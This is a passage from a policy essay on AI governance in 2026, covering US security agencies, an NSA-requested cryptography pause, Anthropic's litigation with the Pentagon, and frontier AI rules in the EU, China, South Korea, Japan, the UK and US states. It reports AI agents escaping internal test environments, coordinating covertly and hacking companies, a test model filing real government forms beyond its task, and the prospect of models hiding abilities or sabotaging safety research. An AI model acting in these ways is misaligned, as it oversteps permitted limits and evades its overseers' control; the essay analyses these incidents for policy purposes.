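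Both institutes still depend on developers' cooperation, and the American government was reluctant to publicise it. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the testing programme, but soon took the page down.

### Which dangers count

Security agencies are used to looking for enemies, so they could easily overlook the problem of a model that escapes its developer's control with no enemy behind it. The June 2026 order largely leaves this problem out, since it covers only models with strong hacking ability.

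AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before they attacked Hugging Face in July.

The visa applications that Anthropic itself disclosed in October were a milder case. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

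The Super Intelligence Force's first action was to warn developers about an incident, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The incident involved no attack, though, and did almost no harm. On 16 October the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The president's council of science advisers will write the force's planned risk report, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The report's part on "model control and accountability" explicitly puts loss of control on the security agenda, although the council can only advise.

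The coverage still has a large gap. Stan says the government's planned reporting system is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. This works when something visible goes wrong, but a model that hides its abilities during tests, or quietly sabotages the safety research it is helping with, may cause no incident until it is too late to correct the problem. Catching such a model requires testing it before its developer starts using it internally, and no federal rule mandates those tests.

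Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025) argue in an editorial in *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0* that securitisation gives governments a reason to invest and coordinate but also "narrows policy imagination". They generalise from a collection of case studies and do not test the claim. Events in Washington support it only partly. During 2026 the official list of dangers expanded from hacking to include models that act on their own, but only through pledges, voluntary practices and a commissioned report.

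A defence law does not force officials to define the problem narrowly. Biden's reporting scheme, which used such a law, also covered AI models' ability to copy themselves, and the Trump administration could have asked for the same information.

### Encryption and the cost of secrecy

Encryption protects online banking, private messages and software updates, and much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

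The public learned of the request only in December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times's account that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency. All three companies had stopped by December, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic had held off since October, and Google nearly stopped its work in November. VandeHei is less sure that everyone complied.

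On 2 December the NSA warned publicly that some encryption was weaker than experts had believed. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than almost anywhere else in AI policy. Criminals could have used a published method to read private traffic before banks and hospitals had replaced their software. The government also shortened the secret period by issuing its warning sooner than the companies expected. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make this kind of decision.

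The NSA has conflicting jobs, because it both protects American networks and breaks other people's codes. In the 1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard, which American banks used for decades. It helped make the cipher resistant to an attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. But it also persuaded IBM, which designed the cipher, to accept a key so short that in 1998 campaigners built a machine that could crack it within days. Outsiders could not tell at the time which advice had strengthened the standard and which had weakened it.

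The NSA now wants more than a pause. Reuters describes draft rules under which researchers would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, companies would limit what their customers could do in the field, and the agency would get a first look at significant findings. The government's code-breakers would then learn of a weakness before the people who could repair it. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

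A similar dispute ended in a compromise in 1981. The NSA had worried about academic papers on cryptography, and a committee of researchers and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their drafts. Many did, some refused, and the field still flourished. Mandatory clearances would be harder to defend in court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never settled the question.

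Secrecy seems to have spread from mathematics to AI models. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". If that is right, the Anthropic and OpenAI cases of June 2026 are only the ones that became public. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it as smart and proactive.

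When the NSA keeps secret why it rejected a model, other developers can't check their own for the same fault, and Congress can't write a rule based on cases it doesn't know about. This is true even if the NSA made the right call each time. A new administration could also stop the reviews without anyone noticing.

### When the government is the customer

Security agencies both police AI and buy it. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

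In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. Anthropic refused. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government would accept no restrictions.

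By 3 March President Trump and Hegseth had ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and designated it a "supply chain risk". Congress wrote the laws behind that label mainly to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation at issue in the California case unprecedented.

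| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Statute behind the label | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions | 8 April: let the designation stand for the time being |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Trump administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The government had by then produced the documents meant to justify its actions, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls that record "slim".

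The appeals court in Washington took a different view of a narrower question, whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it. In April the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology in wartime (quoted in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, Washington Examiner). In September the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

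The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Most people would probably rather have elected officials than a software company decide how a country fights, provided the law sets proper limits.

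The September ruling points to a conflict between safety rules and military security. A rule against loss of control would require developers to be able to correct or stop their models after release. The Pentagon argued, and two judges accepted, that a developer's ability to change its model was itself a security risk. A statute could reconcile the two, for instance by requiring developers to keep that ability and to tell the military before using it. Without such a statute, a developer that sells to the government has a commercial reason to give up the ability.

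Military buyers want some of the same things a safety regulator wants. A model that ignores orders is useless to the military, so the Pentagon has a strong reason to pay for reliability tests. But it would test its own versions of the models and could classify the results.

The Pentagon also has reasons to seek out the most dangerous AI abilities. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are accurate, one part of the department was using Anthropic's best hacking model while the department was in court defending its exclusion of the company.

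### Should the state run the laboratories?

Someone who thinks frontier AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon might conclude that the government should build it. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches or surpasses people at every task. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* that the government would inevitably take charge, because no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies.

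State control could help safety because a single owner could halt a training run without persuading rival companies or worrying about antitrust law. It would also have no shareholders to please and could give its safety staff access to everything. The US Navy's reactor programme is an encouraging precedent. Under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it for more than thirty years, the programme became famous for strict training and personal responsibility, and the Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident.

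The government's plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, set the opposite precedent. In December 1949 operators there deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, apparently to help develop ways of detecting Soviet plants. People living downwind found out in 1986. The same government ran both programmes, so government ownership can't explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that the Navy needed foreign ports to admit its ships, while Hanford's operators didn't need any outsider's approval.

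A nationalised laboratory would lose many of its outside checks. Journalists and courts can learn little about classified programmes, and staff who speak up risk prison as well as dismissal. In the American pollution study discussed earlier, regulators were less likely to penalise public facilities than private ones, even though those public facilities were not secret.

A state project might also speed up the race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the assumption that would justify such a project. If China's leaders believe this too, they must see an American project as a threat to their survival, and may sabotage or attack it before it succeeds. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the system. And if the project succeeded, a few officials would hold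 more power than any democracy could easily check.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race if it were confident that the other was holding back too. That favours spending on verification over a crash programme. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring only a modest advantage can reject this conclusion, but then has much less reason to support nationalisation.

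In the earlier racing example, the American leader is at 0.9 and its foreign rival at 0.6. Merging the two American companies would allow a safety level of 0.3, barely more than a law binding both would achieve. But if the merger alarms China into pooling its own laboratories and reaching 0.8, the American safety level falls back to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 90 percent.

An outright government takeover looks unlikely without a crisis. The Cairo Review predicts a gradual "soft nationalization" that starts with mandatory reporting and testing, then requires government consent for some uses, and later brings the laboratories into classified work. A model with alarming new abilities or a Chinese breakthrough could speed this up. The laboratories would stay private but resemble defence contractors, with security clearances and an obligation to put the government first in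 an emergency.

A binding safety rule would be easiest to introduce while AI developers are still ordinary companies and Congress could write reporting and testing duties into a public statute. Defence contractors follow detailed safety requirements, but many of these are in contracts with the department that buys the weapons. Similar terms for an AI developer would cover only the models the government bought, and officials could waive them whenever they needed the next model sooner.

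## Do other states that steer their AI industries regulate them more strictly?

Subsidies, rivalry with China, one alarming model and two very different presidents have all shaped American AI policy since 2023, so it is hard to isolate the effect of economic policy by studying the United States alone. Other governments also steer their AI industries, some much more than the United States does. If steering leads to strict regulation, the governments that direct the most investment should have the strictest rules.

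The table ranks five cases by how much the state directs AI investment, from most to least. The ranking is a judgement, and one could easily swap Japan and the European Union.

| | How far the state directs AI investment | Binding duties on frontier developers, December 2026 | Enforceable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Far: national plans, state funds, pressure to use Chinese chips | Official review before a public launch, mainly of content | Yes |
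| South Korea | Far: the state picks model builders and lends them chips | Risk assessment and incident monitoring above 10^26 training operations | No fines before 2027 |
| Japan | Moderately: large subsidies, mostly for chips | A general duty to cooperate | No penalties |
| European Union | Moderately: public money for data centres that private consortia build | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most capable models | Yes, since August |
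| United Kingdom | Less: heavy spending on public computing, but firms make most choices | None | No |

### The European Union

Of the five, only the EU has a safety rule that meets all four conditions for being binding. The AI Act is public and covers every developer that offers models in the EU. The Commission can enforce it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the Commission's fines.

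The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that may pose a "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of control among these risks. But developers do not need permission to release a model.

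Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after AI agents had broken into other companies, a Commission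 spokesman told developers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over those break-ins, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026). It does not seem to have fined either.

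Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If a court reads the Act narrowly, the strictest of the five regimes would not cover a model that its developer has so far used only internally. European officials also learned of the Hugging Face attack late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post.

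The AI Office is small for its task. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. National authorities enforce the rest of the Act, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

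### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the duties on frontier models, EU lawmakers postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets credit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

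Supporters of the delay argued that technical standards were not ready and that European companies were falling behind. The amendment kept the duties on systemic-risk models and added a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

Lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties, which would have burdened thousands of European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, but kept the frontier duties, which burden a handful of companies, nearly all of them American. European politicians had strong domestic reasons to relax the high-risk duties and few to relax the frontier duties. For catastrophic risk, this was probably the better choice, since a company that uses AI to screen job applications is unlikely to lose control of a frontier model.

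Pressure to relax the frontier duties comes from abroad instead. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would presumably get a similar response.

The EU promotes AI while regulating it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as part of a package with an investment plan and a network of "AI factories", which give companies access to public supercomputers. The larger InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that a single American data centre, owned by Musk's company SpaceXAI, already has about 550,000, more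 than all the planned gigafactories together. Europe would also import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

### China

China directs its AI industry more than any of the others and also has the most intrusive controls on releasing models. The Brussels think tank CERRE, whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, compares governments by how much control the state exerts and how much power private companies hold in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026). It rates state control in China as strong, with companies in effect serving the state's objectives, and traces this policy to the national AI plan of 2017. State funds now invest in chips and AI start-ups, and officials press companies to buy Chinese processors.

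Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and register it if it could influence public opinion, which covers almost any chatbot. A company submits its documents and test results to the local branch of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The branch tries out the model before passing the file to Beijing. Registration is formally a filing, but it works as a licence because the company does not launch until the regulator accepts the file.

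A technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to test, grouped under five headings. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values". The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The 5 percent limit stops developers from passing the test with a model that refuses every question.

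These tests can keep a model off the market, but they mostly don't check for catastrophic risks. A model could pass them all and still be good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so they would not cover a system that escaped during internal testing.

The gap is illustrated by Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 while this system was in force. The British and American testing institutes examined it together, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. In a simulated attack on a company network that required 32 steps to gain full control, K3 completed 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps in one of ten attempts.

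Chinese officials have softened these rules to help the industry. The internet regulator's first draft, in April 2023, required AI output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot can guarantee, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Seven agencies, including the state planning agency, issued the final version three months later. It only required companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it dropped the specific fines.

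China may now be moving towards rules on severe harm. On 3 November 2026 the planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The government listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, so legislation may not come as quickly as promised. The planned standards could still cover both development and launch, which the present review does not.

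The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay isn't binding, but officials watch the Party's journals for guidance, and its publication signals that they can safely raise the subject.

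A Chinese rule on loss of control over AI would probably be enforceable, since the state can stop a company with or without a statute. Court review would be much weaker, because although Chinese companies can sue government agencies, technology firms hardly ever challenge the internet regulator, and the Party supervises the courts.

### South Korea

South Korea promotes and regulates AI in a single statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act provides support, including for data centres, training data and exports. The rest imposes duties, some of them on developers of very large models.

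South Korea's government has gone further than most in choosing who builds AI. In August 2025 it picked five teams to develop a Korean foundation model, lent them chips and data, and planned to eliminate some at regular intervals. It dropped two in January 2026, including the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from a Chinese model. In October 2025 the government and Korean companies also announced that they would buy more than 260,000 chips from Nvidia.

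The safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting scheme and ten times the EU's. The government's decree adds that the model must use the most advanced technology and be able to seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Biden's scheme did not require developers to reduce the risks they found.

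The threshold exempts most Korean developers. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter the model uses. A model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time and trains on 10 trillion tokens, a respectable size for a national model, therefore takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a fiftieth of the threshold. For now, the duties will mostly apply to American companies, as the EU's do.

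Enforcement is the law's weak point. The ministry promised not to impose fines until at least late January 2027, a year after the law took effect. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. By comparison, the EU could fine a developer with yearly sales of €40 billion up to €1.2 billion.

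A small fine might be enough to deter a Korean company that depends on the government for chips and contracts. It would do little to deter an American company, though few companies want an official finding that they broke a safety law.

### Japan

Japan spends heavily on AI but imposes almost no regulation on it. In late 2024 the government announced more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI by 2030, and it has subsidised the chipmaker Rapidus and bought shares in it. Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for over two thirds of the money governments have disclosed for national AI programmes, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

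Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 set up a headquarters under the prime minister and required it to write a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with government policy on AI. The government can investigate when AI violates people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice, but the Act contains no penalties and no special duties for frontier models.

Japanese officials have long governed this way, often getting companies to change course through "administrative guidance", informal requests that firms follow because they will need the same ministry's goodwill later. The AI Promotion Act fits Vogel's point about national styles of rulemaking. In January 2026, when users of Musk's chatbot Grok were making sexual images of real people, the government questioned the company and asked it to improve its safeguards.

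Guidance works best on companies that depend on the government giving it. Rapidus could hardly refuse a request from the Japanese government, its largest backer, but it makes chips rather than AI models. The developers of the most dangerous models are in California and need little from Japan except customers.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has a strong testing institute, and its government promised a law on frontier AI more than two years ago. Labour's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July announced legislation. A year later the government had still not produced it (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

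The government moved faster on investment. In January 2025 it adopted a plan to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and to create "growth zones" where data centres get power and planning permission quickly. It later set aside £500 million for a unit to back British AI companies.

The incidents of mid-2026 revived the idea of a law but did not settle whether there would be one. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address. In October the government announced new security measures, which *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*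 (Muncaster, 2026) describes as small changes to legislation and a new system for responding to incidents.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release. It also points out that nobody has to act when the AI Security Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

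On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new AI law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry was that developers might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

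The EU's experience weakens this argument. The EU has the kind of law that Reynolds fears, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models there. Its economy is about five times as large as Britain's, so a company would accept more regulation to stay there. But a developer that already tests its models to comply with EU law could meet an identical British duty at almost no extra cost. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain.

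The institute's early access is harder to replace, because companies give it voluntarily and before any sale. A British law could put that access at risk even if every developer stayed in the market. If companies withdrew it, ministers would have exchanged their best source of information for a legal power to demand it, and companies that resent the demand can respond slowly and unhelpfully.

The government has nevertheless sought one strong power, to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It proposed this in October as a clause in a cybersecurity bill, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), which describes the discretion as very broad. If the clause passes, officials could test a dangerous model, but developers would have no general duty to make their models safe. British ministers, like American ones, seem to find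 it easier to propose a security power than a safety rule.

### Is there a pattern?

Comparing the five governments two at a time shows almost no relationship between how much they steer their AI industries and how strict their rules on severe harm are. The EU has the strictest rules, followed by South Korea, then China, with Britain and Japan tied for last. Of the ten possible pairs, the government that steers more has the stricter rules in five and the weaker rules in four, and the tenth pair is the tie between Britain and Japan.

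The answer changes if "strict" means how much power officials have over a launch, whatever they use it for. China then ranks strictest, and the government that steers more is stricter in seven pairs and less strict in two, but two unrelated rankings would match that closely about one time in six. People who think state direction leads to strict AI rules often have China in mind, and China's rules are strict mainly about speech.

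The countries also differ in more than economic policy. China is a one-party state. The EU has a long tradition of regulating products before they cause harm, and Japan prefers informal requests. China has developers close to the frontier and Britain hosts Google DeepMind, while the rest have nothing comparable. Any of these differences could explain the rules better than industrial policy does.

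Comparing more similar states helps a little. South Korea and Japan are both democracies and American allies, are well behind the AI frontier, and passed laws to promote AI within six months of each other, but only South Korea's law sets duties for large models. Britain followed EU law until the end of 2020 and now has no counterpart to the AI Act. Neither difference has much to do with how far the state steers the industry.

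The EU and Japan both subsidise AI, but only the EU has a binding safety rule. These two cases are enough to show that industrial policy neither rules out such a rule nor guarantees one.

Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, used a similar method to compare the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and found that governments build more state capacity for AI when their leaders perceive sharper competition. All four governments were building capacity, however, so the comparison lacks a country where leaders saw no rivalry and can't show what would have happened in one.

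Changes within each jurisdiction over time may be more informative, since its legal tradition and type of government stay roughly the same. Governments seem to loosen rules slightly when they promote growth and to tighten them after frightening events. In four of the five cases, officials weakened or postponed rules while trying to help the industry grow. China softened its draft, the EU delayed the high-risk duties, South Korea suspended its fines, and Britain put off its bill. Japan had no rules to weaken. Most of the tightening came after the incidents of 2026, with the EU's investigations, the British clause and China's promise of legislation.

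### The shutdown and the case for home-grown AI

The American shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 was one of those events, and it frightened allied governments because Washington had made no exception for them. Woodward and Rogoyski recount the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Some leaders had already feared this. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that his country was working with other democracies on AI so it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the giant cloud companies. The European Commission had been preparing a package on technological sovereignty since 2025, including a law to expand European cloud and AI computing. The shutdown strengthened these existing plans, because ministers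 asking for money could now cite a real event instead of a hypothetical risk.

Such plans are usually called "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to develop AI with its own computers, data, experts and companies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the GPS signal for civilians, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, at great expense and despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access to AI are even less credible, because private companies own the models and also answer to shareholders and creditors.

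Building a frontier model is much harder than copying GPS, because the best models keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and faster since 2020. Suppose a country could match today's best model for $500 million. If costs grew 2.4 times a year, keeping up would cost $1.2 billion next year, $2.9 billion the year after and $6.9 billion the year after that.

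Matching an old model gets cheaper just as quickly. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A country that waited two years could build the same $500 million model for roughly $60 million, though the model would by then be two years out of date.

Most national programmes also still depend on the United States. About 70 percent of the projects in the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, at home and abroad, but still relies on American chips.

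Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend more modest goals. For tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, a country can run capable models on its own computers for hospitals, power grids and government offices, using either licensed models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. For tens of millions a year, it can also employ people who can test models independently. These testers would be useful to a safety regulator too, and a government can justify the expense to voters as a matter of independence.

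### Would more national developers make common rules harder?

A government with a national AI champion has a reason to shield it from regulation. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI, and both had lobbied against the rules. The final Act kept binding rules in a narrower form, but it might not have if several European countries had had frontier AI developers.

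More developers also mean more competitors in the race, which usually makes disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. More governments would also have to sign any international agreement, and each new developer would give its government a reason to hold out for better terms.

CERRE wants the EU to work with middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan, and to encourage a larger number of competing AI companies with only moderate state control. It expects this to leave more room for different kinds of innovation, but acknowledges that officials find it harder to see what is happening in an industry with many small players. That may be acceptable in ordinary competition policy, but it is a serious drawback for managing catastrophic risk, because a regulator has to find the one developer that is being careless.

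On the other hand, a country that can do without American models has less to fear from regulating them. Reynolds opposed a law because Britain might lose access to those models. If Britain had good models of its own, losing access would matter less, and Parliament could set terms as the EU has. Independence could therefore make national rules easier to pass, though it also makes a common rule harder to negotiate.

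Neither effect will be large in most countries, because they won't have frontier developers. They will run downloaded models, many of them Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski favour this as a hedge because no foreign government can switch off a model that a country already holds. But the developer can't correct or recall that model either, and users can train its safeguards away. A rule that binds only developers would therefore have to work before release, which is one reason the British committee wants stronger safeguards for what it calls "irreversible release".

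Producer countries could reduce the demand for such hedges by guaranteeing access. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear power. The United States could promise not to cut off allies that adopt common safety rules, which would give them a reason to adopt the rules and less reason to build rival models. But a president can withdraw a model with a confidential letter, so the promise would have to bind the president, and after June 2026 allies would want it in an American statute.

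## Will American lawmakers replace executive discretion with law?

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so officials had to stretch export law to stop a model in June 2026. Some states have already acted. California's law has bound developers since January 2026, and several bills now before Congress borrow its definitions.

### What already binds developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

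| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a safety plan and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
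| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California's law requires a developer's safety plan to explain how the developer measures and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading control. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They are forbidden to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger.

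Both laws pass the four-part test for a binding safety rule, though California's passes only narrowly on enforcement. They are public, they cover every developer above the thresholds, and they address loss of control. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law, and a court sets the penalty. But no California agency tests models, and each developer writes its own plan, so the state mostly punishes companies for breaking their own promises. A company could lawfully release a model it knew was dangerous if its plan allowed the release and it made the required disclosures. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. New York will add an office inside its financial regulator to oversee developers, which is the beginning of a specialised agency.

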